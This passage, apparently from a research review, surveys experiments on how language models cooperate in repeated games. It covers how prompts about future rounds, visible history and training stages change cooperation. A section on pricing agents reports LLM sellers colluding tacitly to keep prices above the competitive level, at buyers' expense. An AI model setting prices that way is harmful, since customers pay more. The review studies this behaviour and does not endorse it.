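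An experiment could decide between these explanations by keeping the nine cooperative rounds in the prompt and stating plainly that the next round is the last. If the models then defected, they probably hadn't noticed before that the game was ending. Liu and colleagues' final-round prompt includes such a statement. Llama's cooperation needs a different explanation, because it always cooperated in the single-round game too.

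Another of Pal and colleagues' experiments, which changed the payoffs, provides some evidence of habit. In its most extreme version, players earned 10 points each whether both cooperated or both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 20 and left the other with nothing. Cooperating therefore only moved 10 points from one player to the other, so the two gained nothing if both did it. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama still opened with cooperation in all fifty trials, while Gemini did so in 14 and GPT-5 in 8. Neither self-interest nor a wish for equal outcomes would explain this, but a learned tendency to cooperate in anything resembling a prisoner's dilemma would. These were opening moves in games without a known end, so the same habit doesn't necessarily explain what the models did in round ten.

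*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* favours the idea that the newer Claude models value cooperation for its own sake. The models' explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. The paper also allows that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to cooperation. The wording of the explanations can't settle this, because a model that wrongly expected more rounds could also write about mutual benefit. It would be stronger evidence of a preference if a model explained that no round follows and that defecting would earn more, but that it will cooperate anyway.

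Varying how many points a model gives up by being fair would provide a further test. In that study's four prisoner's dilemmas, defecting against a cooperator earns 4, 5, 6 or 7 points and mutual cooperation earns 3, so a model that cooperates with such a partner in the last round gives up between 1 and 4 points. A model with a moderate preference for fairness should defect more often as that loss grows, whereas one that has overlooked the end of the game has no particular reason to change its behaviour in round ten alone.

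## The same instruction in different games and training stages

Most of the experiments described so far used the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. Liu and colleagues tested the same pair of instructions in seven games. Telling models that the game would continue made them clearly more cooperative in one game and clearly less cooperative in another. In the other five, the average effect was small.

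### Two prompts and one scripted past

The two prompts are the last-round announcement and the continuing prompt described earlier, which combines a 99 per cent chance of another round with visible actions and a long-run goal. Both use the same payoffs, model, round number (41) and record of earlier rounds.

The researchers wrote the records themselves. A model saw either no record or the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one of seven patterns, for a total of 22 conditions. In five of the patterns, either everyone cooperated, nobody did, only the model did, only its partners did, or the players alternated. The other two patterns changed after round 20, one from everyone cooperating to only the model cooperating, and the other from nobody cooperating to everyone cooperating. For each prompt and condition, the researchers drew 20 answers, each giving an action without a rationale.

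The 21 models belong to seven lineages, each with versions from three stages of training. The pretrained version has learned only to continue text. The fine-tuned version has also learned from demonstrations of good answers, and the optimised version was then trained further on preferences or rewards. All are small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

### The seven games

- In the public goods game, three or five players each keep one point or put it into a pool. Every point in the pool pays each player between 0.4 and 0.8 points.
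- In the common-pool resource game, three players each take a small or a large amount, and every unit taken lowers the value of all the others. In one version, each player earns 3.3 points if all show restraint and 2.7 if none does, but a player who takes more while the others hold back earns 4.2.
- In the donation game, each of three players can give up some points so that both of the others gain. If giving costs 0.6 and brings each of the others 0.6, everyone ends up 0.6 better off when all three give.
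- In the volunteer's dilemma, three players all receive a benefit, for example 4 points, if at least one of them pays a cost of 1.5. A second volunteer pays the cost but adds nothing.
- In the assurance game, three players choose between a safe 3 points and a joint project. The project pays slightly more, for example 3.6, if enough players join, and nothing if too few do.
- In the trust game, an investor can keep 10 points or invest them with two trustees, who may return part of the proceeds. In one version, each trustee receives 15 and can return 7, which would leave the investor with 14.
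- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the higher claimant pays a penalty of the same size.

Cooperation in the traveller's dilemma means making a high claim. Suppose claims run from 2 to 9 and the bonus is 1.7. If both players claim 9, each gets 9 points. If one claims 8 instead, that player gets 9.7 and the other gets 6.3, so undercutting gains 0.7 points and lowers the partner's score by 2.7.

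*CoopEval* applies this reasoning to a smaller version with claims from 2 to 5. Claiming 5 never earns more than claiming 4 and sometimes earns less, so a rational player rules it out. Once both players have ruled out 5, the same argument applies to 4 and then to 3, which leaves only 2. In the larger version, players who reason this way get 2 points each when they could have had 9, so a low claim is the less cooperative choice.

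### What the instructions changed

The next table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged over the three training stages. Claims in the traveller's dilemma are on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest). The last column is the standard deviation of the change across the seven lineages.

| Game | Last round | Continuing | Change (points) | Spread across lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
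| Common-pool resource | 43.9 | 59.0 | +15.1 | 9.7 |
| Donation | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 | 9.9 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.0 | 7.5 |
| Assurance | 72.9 | 75.1 | +2.2 | 10.8 |
| Trust | 73.9 | 75.4 | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| Public goods | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| Traveller's dilemma (claims) | 53.2 | 40.7 | −12.6 | 8.2 |

Only two of these averages are larger than their spread. If the seven lineages were a random sample of models, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about +6 to +24 points in the common-pool game and from −20 to −5 in the traveller's dilemma. The intervals for the other five games would include zero.

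The table shows that most of the small averages combine effects in opposite directions. If seven numbers all have the same sign, their standard deviation can't exceed √7, or about 2.65, times the size of their mean, a limit reached when six of them are zero. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is well above this limit in public goods, assurance and trust, and is 3.3 in the donation game, so at least one lineage in each of these games must have moved against the average. In the volunteer's dilemma, the ratio is 2.5, just below the limit.

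The last-round column shows that these smaller models cooperated in 74, 44 and 61 per cent of choices in the public goods, common-pool and donation games respectively, although defecting always earns more in a final round of these games. Larger models that cooperated in round ten of ten might have overlooked that the game was ending, but here the prompt stated it plainly.

For comparison, a hypothetical player might cooperate only if the game continues and either everyone cooperated in the latest round or there is no record. This player would cooperate in 7 of the 22 conditions under the continuing prompt and in none under the last-round prompt, a difference of 32 percentage points. The common-pool effect is about half as large and starts from a much higher level of cooperation.

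### Effects at each training stage

The averages also combine three stages that responded differently. This table gives the change in percentage points at each stage, with the standard deviation across lineages:

| Game | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | +6.2 ± 4.0 | +14.0 ± 10.4 | +25.1 ± 20.6 |
| Donation | −0.8 ± 7.2 | +5.5 ± 12.7 | +4.4 ± 12.2 |
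| Volunteer's dilemma | +3.6 ± 5.1 | +2.8 ± 10.8 | +2.8 ± 11.0 |
| Assurance | +1.0 ± 6.3 | +3.8 ± 16.6 | +1.6 ± 12.9 |
| Trust | −0.2 ± 1.8 | +3.2 ± 9.3 | +1.5 ± 8.0 |
| Public goods | −0.1 ± 3.4 | +2.5 ± 6.4 | −3.9 ± 6.8 |
| Traveller's dilemma (claims) | −8.4 ± 9.5 | −11.4 ± 7.2 | −17.9 ± 14.3 |

In the common-pool game, the average effect quadruples from the pretrained to the optimised stage. In the traveller's dilemma it doubles, but in the uncooperative direction. In the other games the averages stay small while the spread across lineages grows. The average and the spread together give the typical size of a single lineage's response, whatever its direction. In all seven games, that size is larger at both later stages than at the pretrained stage. In the assurance game, for example, it rises from about 6 points to 16, then falls to 12.

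Later training therefore seems to make models more responsive to the instructions, though they still differ in how they interpret them. Some increase is unsurprising, since fine-tuning teaches models to follow instructions, and some pretrained models may hardly use the prompt at all. In five of the 200-round games, pretrained SmolLM2 cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time whatever the payoffs, but in the traveller's dilemma it made claims close to the minimum. This looks more like a tendency to pick one answer than a preference for cooperation.

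The change of sign in public goods, from +2.5 to −3.9 points, is weaker evidence. With seven lineages, each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so neither is clearly different from zero. Another test by Liu and colleagues, which used records from real public goods games and asked for a rationale before the choice, found a positive effect. Optimised models contributed 41.4 per cent of the time under the continuing prompt and 34.6 per cent under the last-round prompt, a rise of 6.8 points. When the researchers hid the records, the rise was about 17 points. This test also used different payoffs from the first, so it isn't clear which change reversed the sign.

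### Why the games might differ

Small effects make sense in two of the games, because the promise of future rounds gives players less reason to change their behaviour. Joining the assurance project is the best choice even in a last round if enough others join. Volunteering is also best in a last round if nobody else will do it.

Incentives don't explain the rest of the pattern. Suppose that a single defection ends cooperation for good, as with grim trigger. In the traveller's dilemma with claims up to 9, undercutting gains 0.7 points once and then costs 7 points in every later round, so high claims are worth maintaining if the chance of another round is at least 0.7/7.7 = 0.09. The same calculation for every payoff setting gives these maximum thresholds:

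| Game | Highest δ needed | Change under the continuing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.17 | −12.6 |
| Public goods | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Trust | 0.90 | +1.5 |
| Donation | 0.91 | +3.0 |
| Common-pool resource | 0.93 | +15.1 |

The stated 0.99 chance of another round is above the threshold in every game, so cooperation can be an equilibrium in all of them. But the models' cooperation rose most in the game with the highest threshold and fell in the game where even a slight chance of another round would be enough to support it.

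The two large effects may have the same cause. The continuing prompt led models to choose smaller amounts in both the common-pool game and the traveller's dilemma, as if they followed a rule such as "take less when there is a future". Taking less is the cooperative choice in the common-pool game and protects everyone's earnings, but it lowers them in the traveller's dilemma, where cooperating means claiming more. If this conjecture is right, the lineages that restrained themselves most in the common-pool game should also have lowered their claims most in the traveller's dilemma.

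The common-pool game's theme may add to the instruction's effect. A shared resource brings to mind fisheries and pastures that people can exhaust, and mentioning the future may strengthen the association. But the resource in this game does not run out. Each round's payoffs depend only on what the players take in that round, so taking less can raise later payoffs only by influencing the other players. Another possibility for the traveller's dilemma is that the words "long-run points" led models towards the textbook answer, the lowest claim. Describing the same payoffs with a different story would help separate these explanations.

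### One decision is not a long game

These percentages are for single choices after an invented past, and they are a poor guide to how the same models behave over many rounds. The 200-round games also had continuing prompts. Averaged over the three training stages, models that could see up to forty past rounds cooperated about 26 per cent of the time in the 200-round donation game, compared with 64 per cent in the single decisions. In the public goods game, the figures were about 44 and 73 per cent.

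Part of the gap may come from the answer format, since the models were asked for a rationale in the long games. The records also differ. In about half of the scripted conditions, all the partners had cooperated in the latest round. In a real game, the record contains the players' reactions to each other, and a few defections can lead to many more. An instruction that raises cooperation by 3 points in one decision could have a larger effect over 200 rounds if it prevents an early breakdown, or no effect if the breakdown happens anyway.

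### When cooperation harms buyers

Cooperation is desirable in most of these games because the players are the only people affected. In a market, sellers who cooperate to keep prices high are colluding, and their customers pay more. Each seller can still gain by undercutting the others, much as in the traveller's dilemma. Expectations about the future matter here too, because a seller may keep its price high for fear that a cut would start a price war later.

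In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price, was 1.47. The price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 1.92. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits but could not communicate.

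All the main prompts named long-run profit as the top priority. One version then repeated that goal and warned against actions that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged exploration, including risky options, and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both versions produced prices above the competitive level over 21 runs each. The version that mentioned undercutting led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. The version that repeated the profit goal led to clearly higher prices, and profits close to the joint maximum.

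Like the reminder in SODE, the remark about undercutting emphasised information the model already had. When the researchers asked agents with either prompt whether a lower price would usually sell more, all of them said yes. Here, though, the added encouragement to explore may also have affected prices. A similar change of emphasis affected profits in auctions. Bidders told that lower bids mean higher profits earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent.

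Both pricing prompts contained the long-run goal, so the horizon doesn't explain the difference between them. Fish and colleagues tested the horizon's effect more directly by changing the goal in the undercutting version. The new text still mentioned profits over many periods but added that profit received sooner is always preferable. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that discussing the future, even to play it down, made the model consider it more. The instruction was also very weak, because a seller that values next period's profit at 99 per cent of today's also prefers profit sooner but has almost as much reason to collude as one that doesn't discount at all.

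Concern about price wars affected the agents' prices. The researchers went back to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked for a new price. Prices rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Both shifts are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and joint-profit prices.

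*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) treats the effect of small prompt differences as a regulatory problem, since authorities may have to examine sellers' instructions as well as their prices and code. The paper bases this concern on the GPT-4 results, and there is little evidence on how far the wording effect extends to newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-goal version with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79. Prices were therefore still above the competitive level after two years of model development, but the experiment can't show whether the wording still mattered because it didn't include the undercutting version.

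Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared similar prompts in markets with three sellers. One prompt stressed "maximizing long-run cumulative profit", and the other added that a lower price may increase sales. They scored profits so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the joint maximum:

| Model | Long-run profit prompt | Prompt mentioning lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.41 | +0.31 |
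| GPT-5 | +0.38 | +0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.02 | +0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.53 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.08 | −2.06 |

None of the differences for the three proprietary models was statistically significant, and Haiku's went in the opposite direction. With three runs per prompt, the experiment could have detected only very large effects. The differences for Qwen (p = 0.044) and Llama (p = 0.010) passed the usual threshold, but neither would pass after a correction for testing eight models. Llama's scores also imply that it sold at a loss with both prompts, so its response to the wording is weak evidence about collusion.

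Giving the future an explicit weight has had a much larger effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise discounted profit, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for short-sighted ones. The costs and demand matched those in the GPT-4 experiment. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ten runs per condition, two patient sellers settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive level, while two short-sighted sellers settled at 1.47. A mixed pair settled at 1.62, or 10 per cent above the competitive level, although the paper's model predicts that such a pair would return to the competitive price because collusion requires both sellers to be patient enough.

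GPT-5-mini reacted in the same direction but far more strongly. Over five runs per condition, two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average and two short-sighted ones charged 1.05. Neither price suits the stated goal. The study's demand formula implies that two sellers charging 2.31 earn only about 7 per cent more than at the competitive price, and 29 per cent less than they would at 1.92. At 1.05, they earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, and either could more than triple its profit in the current period, the only one it was supposed to care about, by raising its price to 1.30. The agents did not know the demand formula, however, and had to learn from their sales.

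## When the record of past rounds outweighs the promised future

Cooperation can collapse even when a model is told in every round that the game has a long future. As the game goes on, the record of past moves takes up more of the prompt and can affect the model's choice more than the sentences about the future do. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in games of up to 500 rounds. Some of the same researchers later wrote CoopShift, which tests how the pattern changes with training.

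### The same promise for 500 rounds

The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In each game, two or three copies of one model played together. Every prompt contained the three elements of CoopShift's continuing prompt: a 99 per cent chance of another round, actions that stay visible in future rounds, and a long-run goal. The prompts differed only in how many of the most recent rounds the models could see: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. The models reasoned briefly in writing before each move, and the researchers ran each combination three times.

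The promised future was long enough to support cooperation in all four games. Against grim trigger, a selfish player needs a chance of another round of at least 0.25 in the traveller's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in a simplified trust game where both players move at once. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices with two and with eighty visible rounds:

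| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
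| Mistral-7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |

Liu and colleagues call lower cooperation with a longer visible history the "memory curse". They count it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In 15 of those, cooperation fell by more than 20 points when the visible history increased from two rounds to eighty. The three smaller declines all occurred with Mistral. In the other ten combinations, cooperation was close to 100 per cent at both lengths.

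Even a short record can have this effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the fall in GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation came between three visible rounds, when it cooperated 84.9 per cent of the time, and five, when it cooperated 36.2 per cent. The effect depends on the game as much as on the model. Llama-3.3 cooperated almost always in three games but hardly ever in the trust game with eighty visible rounds.

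Hiding the record usually made cooperation rarer too. Llama-3.3 contributed to the public pool 2.9 per cent of the time with no visible history, but always contributed when it could see one round. The prompt made the same promise about the future in both cases, so the promise alone was not enough to make the model cooperate. The prompt also said in both cases that the other player would see the current action, which was false when nobody could see any history.

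### How one defection can end cooperation

The researchers trace the collapse to an isolated defection. The models' answers vary at random, so even a mostly cooperative model defects now and then, and its partner may retaliate. If the players can see only the last two rounds, both moves soon drop out of the prompt, but if they can see the last eighty, the moves stay there for eighty rounds and any further retaliation adds to them. Defections eventually fill the record, and a language model tends to continue the patterns in its prompt.

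A longer record also makes trust harder to restore after defection. Suppose a player trusts its partner only if at least half of the visible rounds were cooperative. After a long run of mutual defection, restoring trust takes one cooperative round if the last 2 rounds are visible and 40 if the last 80 are.

As more past rounds were visible, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning shifted from what cooperation could earn to what had already happened. With two visible rounds, it argued for contributing to the public pool because "future rounds are highly likely" and its example could encourage others. With twenty, it decided to contribute only if both partners contributed together. If all three copies of the model follow that rule, none of them contributes first. With eighty, in round 500, it merely copied the last line of the record, in which everyone had defected, and defected again.

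That caution is hard to justify given the promised future. A player who contributes alone gets 0.5 points instead of 1, while a return to full contribution would give everyone 1.5 per round. At a 99 per cent chance of continuing, a player can expect 99 further rounds, so restoring cooperation for good would gain each player about 50 points. Giving up half a point to try is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1 per cent.

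Word counts from the models' reasoning only partly support the idea that they dwell on past wrongs. In the five models analysed, defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as frequent with eighty visible rounds as with two, but cooperative words became rarer, falling by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. The models apparently wrote less about the gains from cooperation without becoming much more suspicious. This change could also result from the collapse in cooperation, since a model whose record shows only defections has little cooperation to write about.

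In another test, one player in the trust game saw a record of two rounds and its partner saw a record of eighty. The player with the longer record cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 points. This fits the explanation because both players were reacting to the same game, but the longer record always went to the same role, and the two roles have different payoffs. Results were less consistent in public goods games where some players saw short records and others saw long ones. Llama-4-Scout contributed about 90 per cent of the time in these mixed groups, compared with 83 per cent in groups with only short records and 46 per cent in groups with only long ones.

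### Replacing the record

The decline could come from the length of the prompt or from what the record contains. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept eighty rounds in the trust-game prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The last column of the table repeats the results for prompts that contained only two rounds:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real | Only 2 real rounds |
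|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

Length alone can't explain the collapse, because cooperation recovered in prompts that still had eighty rounds. With 78 invented rounds, every model cooperated more than it did with only two real rounds in the prompt, so a long record can support cooperation if its contents are cooperative. Most of the improvement had disappeared by the time forty of the rounds were real.

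A variant in the traveller's dilemma confirms that the contents of the invented record matter, at least for some models. In this variant, the record also included rounds in which both players made the lowest claim, in proportion to the models' own play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 42 per cent with the purely cooperative record to 3 per cent with the mixed one, and Mistral's fell from 52 to 29 per cent. Both Llama models stayed at about 100 per cent with either record.

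The invented rounds are strong, though false, evidence that the partner is reliable, so any conditional cooperator should become more cooperative after seeing them. These results therefore don't show that the models were wrong to react as they did to their real records.

### Removing the written reasoning

The researchers also repeated the games but told the models to give only their action. They suggest that written reasoning gives a model space to list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify. For each model, they highlight the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most. With eighty visible rounds, Llama-3.3 cooperated 6.9 per cent of the time in the trust game with reasoning and 100 per cent without it. Qwen's rates in the traveller's dilemma were 8.0 and 85.2 per cent, respectively.

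The effect was usually smaller than in the most affected games. Across all 28 combinations, cooperation with eighty visible rounds was higher without written reasoning in 17, lower in four and the same in seven. As the number of visible rounds rose from two to eighty, cooperation fell by an average of about 27 points with written reasoning and about 15 points without it.

Written reasoning therefore seems to account for part of the decline. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game still fell from 90.6 to 1.6 per cent when it was instructed to give only an action. However, OpenAI trained both GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so the instruction may have removed the explanation without stopping the reasoning. In the public goods game with eighty visible rounds, by contrast, Gemma contributed 53 per cent of the time with written reasoning and never without it.

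Several of the results without reasoning oddly jump to roughly the level found with reasoning when three rounds are visible, then jump back. Gemma's contributions, for example, go from 0 per cent with two visible rounds to 79 per cent with three and back to 0 with five. Some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt, but this would not affect the comparison between two and eighty rounds.

### Training a model to write about the future

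In another experiment, the researchers changed the model and left the prompt alone. They collected reasoning that six models had written in the public goods game and used a language model to select passages that clearly looked ahead. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 of these passages. With eighty visible rounds, its cooperation changed as follows:

| Game | Before | After | Change (points) |
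|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | +14.7 |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% | +49.6 |
| Trust | 34.8% | 100.0% | +65.2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | +79.3 |

Liu and colleagues selected the passages for their reasoning, not their final action, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught Mistral to cooperate, and the reasoning about the future may have contributed little.

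The researchers answer that the effect carried over to three games that were not in the training data, so Mistral can't just have memorised an action label. This argument holds only for the traveller's dilemma. The label A0 stood for cooperation in the public goods game and, according to the published rules, in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game as well. In the traveller's dilemma, A0 is the lowest claim, so a model that repeated the label would have cooperated less. Mistral chose the highest claim, A3, so it had evidently learned something more general than a label, but this could still be a habit of picking the cooperative option. Even so, 12 to 25 per cent of its runs in this game collapsed into undercutting when it could see 5, 20 or 40 rounds.

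Games against a partner who always defects would help show whether a model weighs future gains or has simply learned to cooperate, since only a model that weighs future gains should stop cooperating with such a partner. Another useful control would be to train a model on cooperative passages that never mention the future.

### Visible history before and after training

In CoopShift, Liu and colleagues looked for the memory curse at each stage of a model's training by comparing 200-round games with two and with forty visible rounds. The next table gives the change in cooperation from two visible rounds to forty, in percentage points, averaged over all the games except the traveller's dilemma:

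| Lineage | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

The longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 point on average before post-training, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the final stage. Most of the effect appeared during fine-tuning, when the models learned from demonstrations. The further 3-point increase in the final stage is less certain, because its 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. The exception is InternLM2, which showed its largest decline before post-training.

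A pretrained model can show a small effect without handling a long record well. SmolLM2's result of 0.0, for example, probably reflects its tendency to give one fixed answer.

Later training can raise cooperation without removing the sensitivity to history. In a study of Nemotron at seven stages of training, a late round of reinforcement learning for instruction following raised cooperation with both short and long records. But cooperation still fell more from two visible rounds to forty than it did in the pretrained version.

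### The same decision with the record shown or hidden

When copies of a model play each other, a change in training alters both how the model reacts to a record and what the record contains. To keep the contents fixed, Liu and colleagues saved records from public goods games and asked fine-tuned and optimised models for a single new decision. They either showed or hid the record, and announced either a last round or a continuing game. The models contributed at these rates:

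| Stage | Instruction | Record shown | Record hidden | Effect of showing it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Continuing | 41.9% | 58.2% | −16.3 |
| Fine-tuned | Last round | 35.8% | 51.5% | −15.7 |
| Optimised | Continuing | 41.4% | 63.4% | −22.0 |
| Optimised | Last round | 34.6% | 46.6% | −12.0 |

At both stages, models that saw the record and expected the game to continue contributed less than models that saw no record and knew that the round was the last. On average, then, seeing the record lowered contributions more than expecting future rounds raised them. The record also weakened the instruction's effect in the optimised models, but not in the fine-tuned ones, where the instruction added between 6 and 7 points with or without the record.

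Lineages differed widely from these averages. For optimised models in the last round, the standard deviation of the record's effect was 32 points, compared with an average effect of 12. The records also came from the models' own games, where cooperation had often broken down. A record of steady cooperation might well have raised contributions, as the invented rounds did in the trust game.

In the last round, the past should not matter to a player who only wants a high score. But showing the models the record lowered their contributions in that round by 12 to 16 points. They may have been retaliating for earlier defections or continuing a pattern in the text, but they can't have been protecting future rewards.

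### Being told of a long game and playing one

Future rounds can affect a model only through what the prompt says about them, while past rounds can also affect it through the record of play. Making games longer therefore tests something different from only describing them as longer.

In the memory-curse games, the stated chance of another round never changed, so any trend during a game must have come from the play itself. The payoffs suggest that cooperation often declined over time. With eighty visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 114 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection yields 100 and mutual cooperation 200. When Liu and colleagues gave less weight to later rounds, so that about half the weight fell on the first 69, the average was 134, so the model must have earned more in the early rounds. Gemma's average in the traveller's dilemma was instead lower with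 more weight on the early rounds, at 2.8 points compared with 3.3 over the whole game.

Cooperation collapsed even though the games were also longer than the prompt suggested. At the stated chance of continuing, only about one game in 150 would reach the 500-round limit. Every game seems to have reached it, since the analysis covered 378,000 reasoning traces, exactly 500 for each of the 756 games.

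Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, varied the actual number of rounds (10, 20 or 30). Ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, many of them held by other agents. An agent could request information, send it to others and submit finished tasks. An agent lost nothing by sending information, and every agent was prompted to maximise the group's revenue.

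Longer games affected the models differently. The researchers compared each model with a simple program that always requests what it needs, answers requests and submits finished tasks. GPT-5-mini completed 66 per cent as many tasks as this program over 10 rounds but only 39 per cent as many over 30. OpenAI's o3 rose from 15 to 25 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 77 to 83 per cent. The other five models did worse relative to the program in the longer games, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

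These results are weak evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because agents gave up nothing by helping others. They also don't separate the effect of stated length from that of actual length, since each prompt showed both the current round and the total. Comparing the first ten rounds of the 10-round and 30-round games could separate them. At each of those rounds, agents in both games have played equally long and differ only in the total they have been told, so a difference in behaviour would show the effect of the statement. Comparing early and late rounds within the 30-round games would show what changes as play goes on. Yadav and colleagues report only totals for whole games, which combine the two effects.

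## Other single sentences that change cooperation

Many short additions to a prompt change how often a model cooperates, even when they don't mention the future. To attribute a change in cooperation to the horizon, researchers therefore have to show that words about later rounds have an effect that other words don't.

### Nine added sentences

Pal and colleagues repeated their questions about hypothetical rounds with one extra sentence in the prompt, again collecting fifty answers to each question. None of the nine added sentences mentions later rounds, but the prompt already described an interaction over several rounds and a final reward equal to the total points. In each cell below, the first number is how often the model cooperated in the first round, and the second is how often it cooperated after its partner had exploited it.

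| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 0 | 41 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 13 |
| "Try to get more points" than the partner | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 11 / 0 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
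| "Think about winning." | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| "Play like a pro." | 50 / 0 | 42 / 0 | 49 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 50 / 50 | 50 / 2 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 4 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 50 / 0 | 50 / 40 | 50 / 26 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 50 / 0 | 50 / 48 | 50 / 3 | 50 / 1 | 50 / 0 |
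| "Be a saint." | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 0 |

Constant defection is a sensible response to the first of these sentences, because a player who always defects can never finish behind its partner. "Maximize your own number of points" adds almost nothing to the goal already in the prompt, so it is more puzzling that this sentence made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switch to near-constant defection. The only exceptions came after mutual cooperation, where Gemini still cooperated 12 times out of 50 and GPT-4o 15 times. For two copies of Claude, the instruction to maximise points would lower each player's score from 3 points per round to 1.

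The SODE reminder is also about the player's score, but Qwen3-8B reciprocated more after receiving it. This may be because the reminder contrasts a single round with the entire game, while "your own number of points" implicitly contrasts the model's points with its partner's. Three models may have interpreted the latter as a request to be selfish. When the instruction to maximise points also mentioned the other's welfare, all five models cooperated in the first round every time. However, the two experiments used entirely different models, which could also explain the difference. To test the wording explanation directly, researchers could add "over all rounds" to the end of Pal and colleagues' sentence and check whether cooperation returns.

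Reciprocity doesn't necessarily show that a model is thinking about the future, because a prompt about fairness can also produce it. With "Think about fair outcomes", all five models cooperated at the start and continued to cooperate, and all but Gemini almost always defected after being exploited. GPT-4o also became more forgiving, going from never cooperating after mutual defection to always cooperating. A model that had just understood the value of later rounds might behave similarly. With "Be a saint", by contrast, four models cooperated in every situation, even after being exploited.

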